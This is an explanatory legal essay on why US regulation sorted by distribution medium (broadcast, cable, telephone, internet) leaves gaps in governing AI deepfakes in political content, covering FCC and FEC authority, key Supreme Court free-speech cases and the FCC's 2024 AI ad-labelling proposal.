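# Why Regulating by Distribution Medium Leaves Gaps in Governing AI-Generated Content

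## How US law sorts speech by the channel that carries it

US rules for a fake video of a political candidate depend on the channel that carries it. In July 2024 Elon Musk reposted, on his social network X, a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". If a group had paid a local television station to air the same video, the station would have had duties to a federal regulator and the group would have had to identify itself in the ad. Neither duty applied to Musk's unpaid post on X.

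A distribution medium, or channel, is the means by which content reaches people, such as broadcast, cable, satellite, telephone, print, streaming or social media. Medium-based regulation applies or not depending on the channel. Function-based regulation covers what a communication or company does, such as advertising for a candidate or generating images, whatever the channel. Federal law contains both kinds, sometimes within the same statute.

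The Harris video was a deepfake, meaning realistic audio, images or video made or altered with AI that show a person saying or doing something they never said or did. The free speech advocacy group FIRE explains in *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies* that "deep" refers to deep learning, in which a model trained on recordings of a person learns to reproduce their voice or appearance. FIRE also points out that many deepfakes deceive nobody. It considers the Harris ad obvious satire, though several politicians treated it as dangerous.

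Deepfakes are especially hard to govern with medium-based rules because the same file can go out through many channels. In one afternoon, its maker can post it on X, send it to a television station's advertising department, load it into a streaming service's ad system and turn the soundtrack into a recorded phone call. The AI tools that made the video can also shorten it to thirty seconds or revoice it in Spanish for almost nothing, but airtime still costs money. In 2006 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates money in federal campaigns, chose a "restrained regulatory approach" to the internet partly because ordinary people could reach a mass audience there without paying for access, which television and radio required. A forger with no budget therefore starts on the internet, where federal rules are thinnest.

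### The Communications Act and the FCC

Congress passed the Communications Act in 1934 to combine existing laws on telephone, telegraph and radio into one statute, administered by a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The first FCC had separate bureaus for broadcast, telegraph and telephone, and the Act is still organized that way. LexBlog's *Rewriting the U.S. Communications Act for the 21st Century* (2014) compares the Act's parts, called titles, to industry silos and reports a common complaint among reformers that closely related services fall under different rules. A House committee began a review in 2013 aimed at rewriting the statute, but the titles remained in place in 2025, when the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission* described each of them.

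Title II covers telephone companies as common carriers, which transmit other people's messages without writing their own. Section 202 bars them from discriminating among customers in rates or service, according to a summary by the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance. Congress also put its 1991 limits on automated calls in this title. Those limits bind the person who makes the call and do not cover the same recording in an online video.

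Title III covers broadcasting. A radio or television station needs an FCC licence to use its frequency, and the FCC grants and renews licences according to the "public interest", which neither Congress nor the agency has defined in concrete terms. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Communications Commission* traces this power to the ideas that frequencies are scarce and that the airwaves belong to the public.

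The licence gives the FCC leverage over stations but little authority over what they air. Section 326 of the Act, which the Nevada Broadcasters Association's *The First Amendment's Role in Broadcast and Online Regulation* reproduces, denies the agency "the power of censorship" over radio communications, a term that includes television. In a consumer guide on freedom of speech, the FCC explains that it may not try to keep any point of view off the air and that stations choose their own programmes. The main exceptions, which do not include falsehood, are that stations may not air indecent or profane material between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., or obscene material at any hour. Congress has also limited the stations' own discretion through the no-censorship rule in Section 315, which forbids broadcasters and local cable systems to edit or reject a candidate's own ad because of its content.

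Cable came later and has its own title of the *Communications Act of 1934*, Title VI, which Congress added in 1984. It requires a cable operator to have a franchise, which is permission usually granted by the city or county whose streets the wires run through. The Act applies to cable service only "as provided in title VI", so the FCC cannot simply apply its broadcast rules to cable. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner, told a FIRE interviewer that the agency regulates some of cable "but definitely not content". Her statement is slightly too broad, because the no-censorship rule applies to local cable systems, but it is right about most programming.

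No title gives the FCC comparable power over websites, social networks, streaming services or the companies that make AI models. *Petition for Rulemaking to Explicitly Incorporate Streaming Media Services* (2025), which the campaign finance advocacy group Campaign Legal Center filed with the FEC, quotes the FCC's statement that its power over content "varies by electronic platform" and that it "does not regulate online content". Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, took the same position on streaming in November 2023 and told people who wanted the agency to regulate it to ask Congress. The FCC's authority over a local newscast depends on whether a household watches it through an antenna, a cable box or an app, even on the same television.

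### The election and trade agencies

The FEC administers the Federal Election Campaign Act, which covers only federal races. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) describes campaign finance policy as covering conduct that calls for the election or defeat of federal candidates or solicits money, and some ads that only mention a candidate shortly before a vote. Payers must generally identify themselves in the ads, but as of September 2024 no federal campaign rule required them to tell viewers that an ad contained AI-generated material.

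Nothing in that general remit turns on the channel, but several of the detailed rules do. The FEC's *Making electioneering communications* defines an "electioneering communication" as a broadcast, cable or satellite communication that meets three further conditions:

- it refers to a clearly identified federal candidate;
- it runs within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election;
- at least 50,000 people in the relevant electorate can receive it.

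Anyone who spends more than $10,000 a year on such ads must report the spending. A message sent only by other means is outside the definition, however many voters see it. Television and radio ads must also include a spoken statement of who is responsible for them, and television ads must show a written version for at least four seconds.

A second category, "public communication", is broader and includes newspapers, magazines, billboards, mailings of more than 500 similar pieces and phone banks that make more than 500 similar calls. According to the FEC's *Public communications*, it includes internet material only if someone has paid to place it on another person's site or platform. A campaign's video on a social network therefore counts only if someone paid to place it there.

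Streaming fits neither definition cleanly. In 2022 the FEC extended "public communication" to paid material on another person's "website, digital device, application, or advertising platform", but dropped the word "service" from an earlier draft without explaining why. The Campaign Legal Center fears that advertisers could read the omission as an exemption for services such as Netflix or Hulu. Political advertisers spent about $2.3 billion of their $11.1 billion on streaming in the 2024 cycle. In May 2025 streaming accounted for 44.8% of Americans' television time, compared with 44.2% for broadcast and cable combined.

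The group argues that the FEC could fix this itself. Congress last overhauled the statute in 2002, before YouTube or Netflix streaming existed, and the FEC has updated old terms before. For example, the statute requires committees to pay "by check", yet the agency lets them pay electronically. The argument is stronger for "public communication", because Congress ended that definition with a catch-all for other general public political advertising. The definition of "electioneering communication" lists only three channels, so the FEC would have a much weaker case in court if it interpreted that list to include streaming.

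One part of the same statute restricts speech by its function, whatever the channel. A candidate or a candidate's agent may not pose as acting for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent, and nobody may falsely claim to act for a candidate or party to raise money. The FEC announced in *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) that it would write no new AI rule because this ban was already "technology neutral" and covered AI-assisted media along with forged signatures and doctored documents. But the ban does not apply, on television or anywhere else, to an independent group that fakes a senator's voice to turn voters against the senator and does not ask for money.

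The FEC can currently enforce very little of this on any channel, because it needs four commissioners to act and has two. Greenwood's *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (2026) reports that the agency's backlog of enforcement cases doubled in a year, from 154 to 307, and that the Senate had not voted on two nominees whom President Trump named in February. By December the FEC had lacked a quorum for 19 months, the longest such gap in half a century, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democratic member of Congress took a request about artificial intelligence to the FEC in July. The agency did not have enough members to issue even an advisory opinion.

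Of the three, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the least limited by channel. It acts against unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, with exceptions for certain businesses, including telephone companies when they act as common carriers. If a seller runs a deceptive ad with a deepfake of an actor praising a diet pill, the FTC can sue the seller whether the ad appears on television, in an app or in a magazine. A deepfake of a senator taking a bribe usually sells nothing, so it generally falls outside the FTC's authority on every channel.

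### Free speech limits and Section 230

The First Amendment restricts what these agencies and state legislatures may do. Courts look first at whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what speech says. A ban on fake videos of candidates is content-based because an official has to look at what a video depicts to know whether the ban covers it. Courts usually presume such laws unconstitutional and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. FIRE, which campaigns against existing laws on political deepfakes, considers them highly unlikely to pass. Its description of the test is standard, but its forecast is that of an advocate.

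The Supreme Court recognises no general First Amendment exception for misinformation, but there are narrower exceptions for particular harms, including defamation and fraud. FIRE gives the example of a worker in Hong Kong who sent $25 million to scammers after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. The First Amendment would not have protected those scammers in the United States. Extending a ban on political deepfakes to every channel would close the channel gap, but the law would still face strict scrutiny.

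Intermediate scrutiny is less demanding. The government needs an important interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary to serve it. Courts apply this test to many laws that regulate speech without regard to its message. For example, a town that limits loudspeaker volume at night has a good chance of defending the limit because it applies equally to a campaign speech and an ice cream van.

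A speaker-based law treats speakers differently according to who they are. One example would be a state law that fines anyone who distributes a deceptive video of a candidate but exempts television stations. Courts do not automatically apply strict scrutiny to such distinctions, but they do when the choice of speakers reflects a preference for what those speakers say. An exemption can also weaken the state's defence of its law, because a judge may doubt that the harm is serious if the state tolerates it on television. The Supreme Court has also allowed the government more control over broadcasting (*Red Lion*, 1969) than over cable (*Turner*, 1994) or the internet (*Reno*, 1997).

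Online services have further protection under Section 230, which Congress added to the Communications Act in 1996 and which prevents them from being treated as the publisher of content supplied by others. If a user posts a defamatory deepfake on a social network, the person it depicts can sue the user but generally not the network. A television station that airs the same clip in its own news programme does not have this protection. Section 230 also protects services that remove material in good faith because they find it objectionable. It does not cover content that a service creates, even in part, and it gives no defence against federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

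## Why broadcast, cable and the internet received different free speech rules

Between 1969 and 2000, the Supreme Court developed separate free speech standards for broadcasting, cable and the internet. Each time, the justices looked for a feature of the medium that would justify a special rule, such as the shortage of broadcast frequencies or the single cable wire into the home. Those features still largely determine how strictly the government can regulate AI-generated video on each medium.

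### Scarce frequencies, and a newspaper that could refuse

On November 27, 1964, a Pennsylvania radio station, WGCB, carried a fifteen-minute talk in which the Reverend Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a book against Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. Hargis told listeners that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges and that Cook had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook demanded free airtime to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered it to give Cook the time whether or not he could pay. The station's appeal led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), which became the main authority for regulating what broadcasters air.

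The FCC's order applied the fairness doctrine, a policy that required every station to cover public issues and to fairly reflect opposing views on them. In 1967 the agency added detailed rules. A station that aired an attack on someone's character during a discussion of a public controversy had a week to send that person a script or tape and offer time to respond. A station that endorsed a candidate had 24 hours to notify the rivals.

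Justice Byron White, writing for a unanimous Court, started from interference. Before Congress set up a licensing agency in 1927, stations picked their own frequencies and drowned one another out. Half the country can publish while the other half reads, but two transmitters on one frequency in one town produce only noise, so somebody has to assign frequencies and turn most applicants away. White imagined a hundred applicants for ten frequencies. All hundred have the same claim to speak, so the ten who get licences have no greater First Amendment rights than the ninety who do not. On this view, the government may make the ten share their frequencies, for instance by giving a critic airtime. White described the licensee as a kind of trustee for its community and put the rights of viewers and listeners above the station's.

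This argument supports adding speakers much more strongly than it supports taking speech off the air or letting officials rule on what is true. White noted that the FCC had not stopped the station from airing any programme or publishing its own views, and that official censorship would raise more serious questions.

The broadcasters also argued that technology had ended the shortage. White answered with FCC figures showing that, in the hundred largest television markets, stations and applicants had taken all 264 commercial channels in the older VHF band, but 84 of the 297 in the newer UHF band were still free. Because the free UHF channels weakened his answer, he added that existing stations owed their audiences and network contracts partly to the government's early choice of them, and that they kept this advantage even if a few channels were empty. This point does not depend on how many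 channels are free. A station that received its frequency from the government in 1950 still holds a public privilege, however many videos people can watch online. White declined to decide whether a purely economic shortage, in which the market can support only a few stations, would justify the same rules.

Five years later the U.S. Supreme Court heard almost the same dispute about a newspaper and reached the opposite result. Pat Tornillo, who ran a teachers' organisation and was standing for the Florida House of Representatives, demanded that the *Miami Herald* print his replies to two hostile editorials. A 1913 Florida statute entitled him to have them printed free, in the same type and in as conspicuous a place as the editorials. The Court unanimously struck down the statute in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974).

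Tornillo's side also made a scarcity argument, based on economics. Chains owned nearly half of American daily newspapers, few large cities still had real competition between papers, and starting a new paper was prohibitively expensive. Chief Justice Warren Burger described these conditions at length and did not dispute them. But any remedy would require the government to order newspapers to print something, and he held that the First Amendment forbids such an order. Printing replies costs money and takes up space, and editors who face that penalty may decide to avoid controversy. Even if replies cost nothing, Burger wrote, choosing what goes into a newspaper is the editors' job.

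The two opinions are hard to reconcile. In *Red Lion*, the broadcasters warned that reply duties would frighten stations away from controversial subjects, and White called this speculative. In *Tornillo*, Burger accepted the same prediction about newspapers without asking for evidence, and his opinion does not mention *Red Lion*. White wrote separately in *Tornillo* that the government must stay out of the press's editorial rooms, but he did not explain why a radio newsroom was different. The only distinction left is the physical one, that broadcasters need a government-assigned frequency and newspapers do not.

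The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987 after concluding that it had discouraged stations from covering controversy, and in 2000 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to repeal the personal attack and political editorial rules. The scarcity argument survived because other rules also depend on it. In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on it in *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* to uphold limits on owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community. The argument also supports the rule requiring a station that gives or sells time to one candidate to offer equal opportunities to the others.

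### Indecent words in the living room

One afternoon in 1973, a radio station played George Carlin's "Filthy Words", a twelve-minute comedy routine about words that nobody could say on the air. The FCC did not punish the station but declared that it could have. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the agency 5–4 in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978).

Justice John Paul Stevens gave two reasons, other than scarcity, for letting the FCC restrict swearing on the air. A shortage of frequencies would not have justified the restriction. First, broadcasting has a "uniquely pervasive presence" in American life and reaches people at home, where their right to be left alone is strongest. Listeners tune in and out all the time, so a warning at the start of a programme will miss many of them. Stevens compared telling an offended listener to switch off the radio with telling the victim of an assault to run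 away after the first blow. Second, a bookshop can refuse to sell a book to a child, but a radio plays to whoever is in the room, including children too young to read.

Stevens kept the holding in *Pacifica* narrow. The FCC had treated the broadcast as a nuisance, so the time of day and the likely audience mattered, and he did not decide whether a single expletive would justify any penalty. He also wrote that the Constitution might protect the routine if the FCC's objection could be traced to the routine's political content, which is an obstacle to using the case against a fake video of a senator.

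Few scholars defend the decision. In *The Story of FCC v. Pacifica Foundation*, Samaha (2010) writes that it probably seems ridiculous to most people who teach it, and he calls the evidence for the FCC's mission of protecting children questionable. He also finds the decision dated, since Carlin's routine is tame compared with what anyone could easily find by 2010.

The Court declined to extend the reasoning to a telephone service in *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), striking down a federal ban on indecent recorded messages that people paid to hear by dialling a number. Callers had to take deliberate steps to hear the messages, so the indecency did not take them by surprise. For unsolicited calls, Stevens had already said in *Pacifica* that the option of hanging up does not give an indecent caller constitutional immunity. In these two cases, who started the communication mattered more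 than the technology.

### The cable operator's switch

The Supreme Court had to decide whether the broadcast standard also applied to cable after Congress in 1992 passed "must-carry" rules, which required cable systems to transmit local broadcast stations. A system with more than twelve channels and more than 300 subscribers had to set aside up to a third of its channels for local commercial stations that asked to be carried. Over 60 percent of households with a television subscribed to cable, and most of those no longer used an antenna. Congress feared that cable operators, who competed with the stations for advertising, would drop them and so ruin free television for households without cable. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had struck down two earlier sets of must-carry rules written by the FCC.

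The government defended the 1992 law under the *Red Lion* standard, but in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), eight justices of the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply that standard to cable. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that cable signals do not interfere with one another and that there might soon be no practical limit on the number of cable speakers. The government also argued that broadcasting was special because its market was dysfunctional, and that the cable market was dysfunctional too. Kennedy rejected this argument as well, writing that broadcast law rested on the physics of the spectrum and that merely asserting that a speech market has failed does not justify a lower standard.

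Kennedy did think it mattered that a cable operator owns the wire into the house and can "silence the voice of competing speakers with a mere flick of the switch", whereas a town's only newspaper cannot stop its readers from buying another paper. This bottleneck allowed Congress to protect the stations. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the duty to carry them did not depend on what anyone said, and it sent the case back for evidence. The justices upheld the law in 1997, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*.

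That second decision gives less support for regulating powerful intermediaries than people who cite it sometimes suggest. The vote was five to four, and four justices in the majority, including Kennedy, relied partly on preventing unfair competition by cable companies. Justice Stephen Breyer, the fifth vote, did not rely on that reason and upheld the rules as a way to preserve free television for households without cable. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's dissent repeated her earlier view that the rules were not neutral about content, and accused the majority of failing to examine Congress's reasons properly. A Long Island cable company later asked the Court to overrule both decisions. The government opposed the request, and the Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

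*Turner* also contains the Court's clearest statement on when a law may single out one medium. Kennedy wrote that laws that discriminate among media often raise serious First Amendment concerns but do not automatically call for strict scrutiny. He drew the distinction from earlier tax cases. The Court had struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a handful of newspapers, and an Arkansas tax on general magazines that exempted religious and trade ones. It had upheld an Arkansas sales tax that covered cable but not newspapers, because the tax applied to about a hundred cable systems carrying all kinds of programmes and showed no sign of an attempt to suppress ideas. On Kennedy's account, a rule for one medium can escape strict scrutiny if a special characteristic of that medium justifies it, if it does not single out a few speakers, and if it does not hide a preference for what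 the favoured speakers say.

Suppose a state required AI labels on cable ads and nowhere else. Under that test, the state would have to identify something about cable that makes an unlabelled AI ad worse there than in a magazine. The cable operator's control of the wire would not meet the test, because that control does not affect whether viewers can recognise a fake.

In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Court confirmed that cable's bottleneck does not weaken its protection against rules about content. The case concerned a federal law aimed at "signal bleed", in which households that had not subscribed to a scrambled sex channel could see or hear fragments of it. Operators had to block such channels completely or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and most chose the night hours. The Court applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down, five to four, because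 another provision already let any household ask its operator to block a channel free of charge, and the government had not proved that this would fail if people knew about it. Kennedy, again writing for the majority, stressed that cable operators can block a channel for one household while leaving it on for the neighbours, which broadcasters could not do.

### The internet after Reno

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to send indecent material to minors online or display patently offensive material where minors could see it. The government relied on *Pacifica* to defend the law. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Stevens, who had written the *Pacifica* opinion, explained why it did not justify the Act. The FCC's order about Carlin concerned when a station could air a programme, carried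 no criminal penalty, and came from an agency with decades of experience regulating radio, whereas the 1996 Act was a criminal ban that applied at all hours.

Stevens then listed three grounds on which the Court had allowed special regulation of broadcasting: a history of extensive government regulation, a scarcity of frequencies when the medium began, and its invasive character. He found none of them online. The internet offered low-cost and almost unlimited capacity to perhaps 40 million users, and anyone with a phone line could speak to the world. He did not consider it invasive, because the trial court had found that people seldom came across content by accident and had to take a series of deliberate steps to reach it. The Court concluded that its earlier decisions gave no reason to lower protection for speech online.

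History is the weakest of the three grounds. If a long record of regulation justifies regulating a medium, technologies that arrived when Congress favored regulation stay under tighter control. The other two grounds are claims of fact. Capacity is still plentiful, but the finding about accidental exposure described the web of the mid-1990s, when people typed addresses and clicked on links. A short video service now automatically plays the next clip, which its software chooses from accounts the viewer may never have heard of.

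In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws meant to stop large social networks from removing or demoting certain posts. The Texas law barred the biggest services from doing so because of a user's viewpoint. Defenders of the laws compared the networks to telephone companies and to the cable operators in *Turner*. Five justices joined the part of Justice Kagan's opinion explaining that a company exercises editorial judgment of the kind protected in *Tornillo* when it selects and orders other people's posts under its own standards, as Facebook does in its main feed. A state may not override that judgment to produce the balance of views it prefers. The Court distinguished *Turner* because Congress had acted there to keep local stations alive, not to correct cable's mix of opinions.

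The decision left several questions open. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts because those courts had not considered everything the laws covered, such as direct messages and payment services. Kagan did not address feeds whose software responds only to users' behaviour and applies none of the company's own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the majority, asked whether the answer would change if a platform's owners let an AI tool decide what counted as hateful. Justice Samuel Alito and two colleagues regarded the discussion of Facebook's feed as non-binding. Even so, five justices had treated social networks as more like newspapers than cable systems, which made the bottleneck argument harder to use online.

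*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) moved partly in the other direction. Texas requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Six justices upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, although a similar argument for restricting sexual content online had failed in *Reno*. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, so a state may demand proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. He also pointed to changes in the internet since the 1990s, including smartphones and instant streaming video. Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law depends on the sites' content and burdens adults who have a right to see it.

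In *Paxton*, Thomas compared age checks on pornographic websites to the identification that shops must request from young customers buying pornographic magazines. The decision created no special standard for the internet, and it narrows the legal difference between websites and shops. It gives little support to a state that wants to restrict political deepfakes, because adults have a right to see political speech and no age check could justify keeping it from them.

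### Scarcity, bottlenecks and captive audiences in the case of AI

AI does not create a shortage of channels. It makes video and speech cheaper to produce, so more people compete for the same television airtime, but the internet has room for all of it. Some of what AI development needs is scarce, such as advanced chips and the money to train the largest models, but that scarcity is economic. In *Red Lion*, the Court did not decide whether economic scarcity could justify regulation, and in *Tornillo* it did not save the Florida statute. The Court went further in *Turner* and said that the economics of the broadcast market had never been the basis of broadcast law.

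A better analogy is the noise that White began with. Someone who uses AI to post fifty thousand comments on a town's plan for a new road can bury what the residents wrote. White held that nobody's freedom of speech includes a right to "snuff out the free speech of others", and he gave the example of loudspeaker trucks, whose volume a city may limit. That reasoning might support a cap on automated posting that ignores what the posts say. It would not support a rule about deepfakes, because one fake video does not drown out other speakers. Websites can also filter spam without waiting for a federal agency, whereas no radio station before 1927 could remove a rival's signal from the air.

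If scarcity and the privilege of a free frequency still justify duties on television licensees, Congress could perhaps revive a version of the 1967 rules and give people airtime to respond when a station airs a deepfake of them. Such a rule would follow *Red Lion* closely because it adds a speaker. Requiring an AI label would follow it less closely, since the station would have to say something about the content itself. But the 1967 rules exempted candidates' attacks on one another, where many people would expect the worst fakes.

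The bottleneck argument depends on a company being able to cut off competing speakers. Neither social networks nor AI companies have quite the control that a cable operator had in 1992. If YouTube removes a video, its maker can post it on X, where viewers can watch it over the same internet connection. If one image generator refuses a request, the user can try another or run a downloadable model at home. One could reasonably object that a speaker banned from the two or three services where the audience spends its time is silenced in practice. In *Tornillo*, the Court considered a similar argument about one-newspaper towns and accepted the facts, but still struck down Florida's right-of-reply law.

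A bigger problem for regulators is that a bottleneck justifies forcing the gatekeeper to carry more speech, while a state that wants platforms to remove or label deepfakes is asking for the reverse. If a dominant service blocked a satirist's AI parody, *Turner* would help the satirist if the state could overcome *Moody* and show that the service controlled the only practical route to viewers. It would do little for a politician who wanted the parody removed.

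Captive audiences are the most promising ground of the three, though not for every channel. The argument is strongest for telephone calls, because a recorded call in an AI imitation of a relative's voice comes into the home uninvited, and the person who answers cannot know in advance what it is. For video, it is unclear whether broadcasting still differs from its rivals. Viewers of a streaming service with advertisements see whatever ad the service inserts, often with no way to skip it, just as viewers of broadcast television do. Automatic feeds are arguably more intrusive than the radio in *Pacifica*, because the listener in 1973 had at least picked the station.

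These facts weaken the distinction drawn in *Reno*, but they do not mean the government could treat a feed like a radio station. In *Pacifica*, the Court let the FCC move certain words to another hour, and Stevens placed those words at the edge of First Amendment concern. Criticism of a candidate is at the centre of what the Amendment protects, and moving a political lie to midnight would not solve the problem. The child-protection argument applies best to sexual deepfakes, though *Paxton* would now allow an age check on a pornographic site in any case. For other content, the captive-audience argument helps explain why a label should stay on the screen throughout an ad, since people who tune in late will miss one shown only at the beginning. Whether the government may require the label is a separate question, and the answer should be the same for a broadcast ad as for an unskippable streaming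 one.

### Arguments for and against regulating only some media

Economists had doubted the scarcity argument before *Red Lion*. Ronald Coase pointed out in a 1959 article on the FCC that almost every resource is scarce, including the paper and labour that go into newspapers. More people wanted frequencies than could have them because the government gave them away. If it had sold them and protected the buyers from interference, as the law protects landowners from trespassers, price would have decided who got one. In *Red Lion* the Court assumed that the only alternatives were chaos and licensing in the public interest. Defenders of the decision can reply that an auction would also have left most people without a frequency, and would have favoured the rich.

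The law professor Lee Bollinger agreed that nothing fundamental separated broadcasting from print, but he defended treating them differently. In *Freedom of the Press and Public Access* (1976), he argued that a right of reply lets more people be heard when a few owners control the media, but may also make editors timid and gives officials a tool for punishing critics. If the government regulates one major medium and leaves another free, the public gets some of the benefit, and the free medium limits the damage. Newspapers can print what stations are afraid to air, report on abuses by the regulator, and show what unregulated journalism looks like. On this view, broadcasting became the regulated medium largely because it was new when Congress took it up, while newspapers had a long tradition of independence.

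The theory explains the pair of cases that the Court left unexplained in 1974. Its weakness is that it gives a station owner fewer rights than a publisher because the arrangement as a whole works well. Thomas Krattenmaker and Lucas Powe rejected this in *Converging First Amendment Principles for Converging Communications Media* (1995), arguing that courts should apply the principles developed for print, which leave editorial choices in private hands, to every medium. The government could still pursue diversity by making room for more outlets, but could not supervise what any of them carried. In *The Rise and Demise of the Technology-Specific Approach to the First Amendment* (2003), Christopher Yoo concluded that the technological justifications for treating broadcasting differently, including scarcity and accessibility to children, did not hold up. He also argued that once the same programme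 can arrive by antenna, cable or internet connection, its level of protection cannot sensibly depend on which one delivered it.

Bollinger's 1976 argument for regulating one medium while leaving another free is hard to apply to deepfakes. He was writing about reply rights, when the free medium was newspapers, which had editors who checked facts and were read by a very large share of the public. Today the free medium is the internet, where most forgeries would also first appear. Its users can still expose a fake, often within hours, but they have no obligation to do so, and the people who saw the fake may never see the correction. Bollinger's argument could still justify a small-scale trial of an AI labelling rule on television alone, with the internet as the comparison. If labels made viewers distrust genuine footage, the harm would be visible and limited to one medium.

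The Supreme Court has known for decades that the scarcity rationale is disputed. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), it acknowledged the criticism but said it would not reconsider the rationale without some signal from Congress or the FCC that technology had made a revision necessary. The FCC gave a fairly clear signal in 1987, when it abandoned the fairness doctrine and disputed the premise of scarcity. In *Turner*, the justices acknowledged that courts and commentators had criticised the rationale since its inception, but saw no reason to question it in a case about cable. In 2009, Justice Thomas wrote that *Red Lion* and *Pacifica* were doubtful when the Court decided them and had become more so.

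If the Court followed him, it would close the gap between television and the internet in the way Krattenmaker, Powe and Yoo favour, by giving television stations the protection that websites and newspapers have now. Congress would then find it harder to impose special requirements on stations that air AI-generated content. To lower online video to the broadcast standard instead, the Court would have to abandon much of *Reno* and *Moody*. Kennedy's refusal in *Turner* to treat a dysfunctional market as a reason for weaker protection would be another obstacle.

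## What the FCC could reach: AI in television ads and AI voices on the telephone

The FCC tried twice in 2024 to apply decades-old statutes to AI. In February it ruled that a voice made with AI counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on automated calls. In July it proposed that radio and television stations announce when a political ad contains AI-generated material. The telephone ruling still applies, but the advertising proposal never became a rule.

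### The proposal to label AI in political ads

The commissioners adopted the July proposal by three votes to two, with the three Democrats in favor and the two Republicans, Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington, against. According to the text in the Federal Register (2024), the FCC wanted viewers to know when a political ad contained AI material so that they could judge the ad for themselves. It did not want to ban or restrict AI in these ads, and it expected some benefits, such as cheaper production for small campaigns and messages in a candidate's own voice in several languages.

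When a station agreed to sell airtime, it would have had to tell the buyer about the labelling rule and ask whether the ad contained AI-generated content. If the buyer said yes, the station would have had to run a standard announcement just before or during the ad: "This message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." Radio stations would have had to read it aloud. Television stations could have read it aloud or shown it for at least four seconds, in letters at least four percent of the picture's height. The station would also have had to add a notice to its political file, the online public record of requests to buy political airtime. These duties would have covered issue ads as well as ads for state and federal candidates.

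The station did not have to check the buyer's answer. The FCC expected advertisers to know how they had made their own ads, and most campaigns probably do, but a group that had faked a senator's confession could have answered no. The agency asked for comments on what a station should do if a credible outsider then reported the fake, without proposing an answer. It also left open how a local station could label an ad that arrived inside a network programme, since the station never deals with that advertiser and may have no way to insert an announcement.

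The label would not have distinguished forgeries from harmless production work. The FCC's definition covered any image, audio or video that a "computational technology or other machine-based system" had generated and that depicted a person, event or situation. Taken literally, that includes an animation of a flooded street made with ordinary graphics software. A mayor's ad that used AI to dub her own speech into Spanish would have needed the same label as a group's ad that used AI to make her appear to say things she never said.

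The proposal covered companies that the FCC already had power to regulate, including radio and television stations, cable operators, satellite television and satellite radio, and US studios that send programmes to foreign stations for broadcast back into the United States. Cable and satellite companies had duties only for programming under their exclusive control, so the rules would probably not have covered an ad that a national news network sold itself and sent to every cable system. The proposal did not apply to Netflix, YouTube, Facebook or any other online service.

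### The powers the FCC claimed

For broadcasters, the FCC relied mainly on section 303(r) of the Communications Act, which lets it make rules that the public interest requires. It had used the same power for its rules on broadcast contests, reasoning that stations breach their duty to deal honestly with their audience when they air misleading material. The agency also cited its long-standing position that stations must take reasonable steps to keep false or deceptive material off the air. That position is hard to apply to candidates' own ads, which the no-censorship rule forbids stations to edit or refuse, so the FCC could have required little more than an announcement beside them.

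The FCC's claim to authority over cable was weaker, and it admitted that section 303(r) gave it no rulemaking power there. It relied instead on section 315, which regulates candidates' use of stations and cable systems and authorises the FCC to make rules to carry it out. But section 315's programming duties cover only candidates' ads, so the FCC asked whether it could require announcements only for those. On that reading, a cable operator would have had to label a candidate's own ad but not a fake from an outside group, which has less reputation to lose.

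The FCC tentatively concluded that the proposal would pass any First Amendment test, because a label stops nobody from speaking. It quoted *Citizens United* (2010), in which the Supreme Court called disclosure less restrictive than broader limits on speech. The disclosure in that case told viewers who was responsible for an ad. The FCC's label would go further by telling them, in words the government chose, how the pictures were made. The FCC expected courts to apply no more than intermediate scrutiny to a content-based rule for broadcasters, whereas *Playboy* suggests strict scrutiny for cable, so the same label on the same ad could have been lawful on broadcast television but unconstitutional on cable.

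### Objections to a rule for some screens

In his dissent, Carr mainly argued that the rule would confuse the voters it was meant to inform, because they would see AI notices on some screens and not on others, with no explanation of the difference. This worry is reasonable, since a viewer used to seeing labels on ads during the local news might assume that an unlabelled copy of an ad on YouTube was genuine. Carr also thought that the FCC was acting too close to an election, that wealthy partisans would use the rule to attack rivals' ads, and that Congress had given the job of regulating federal campaigns to the FEC.

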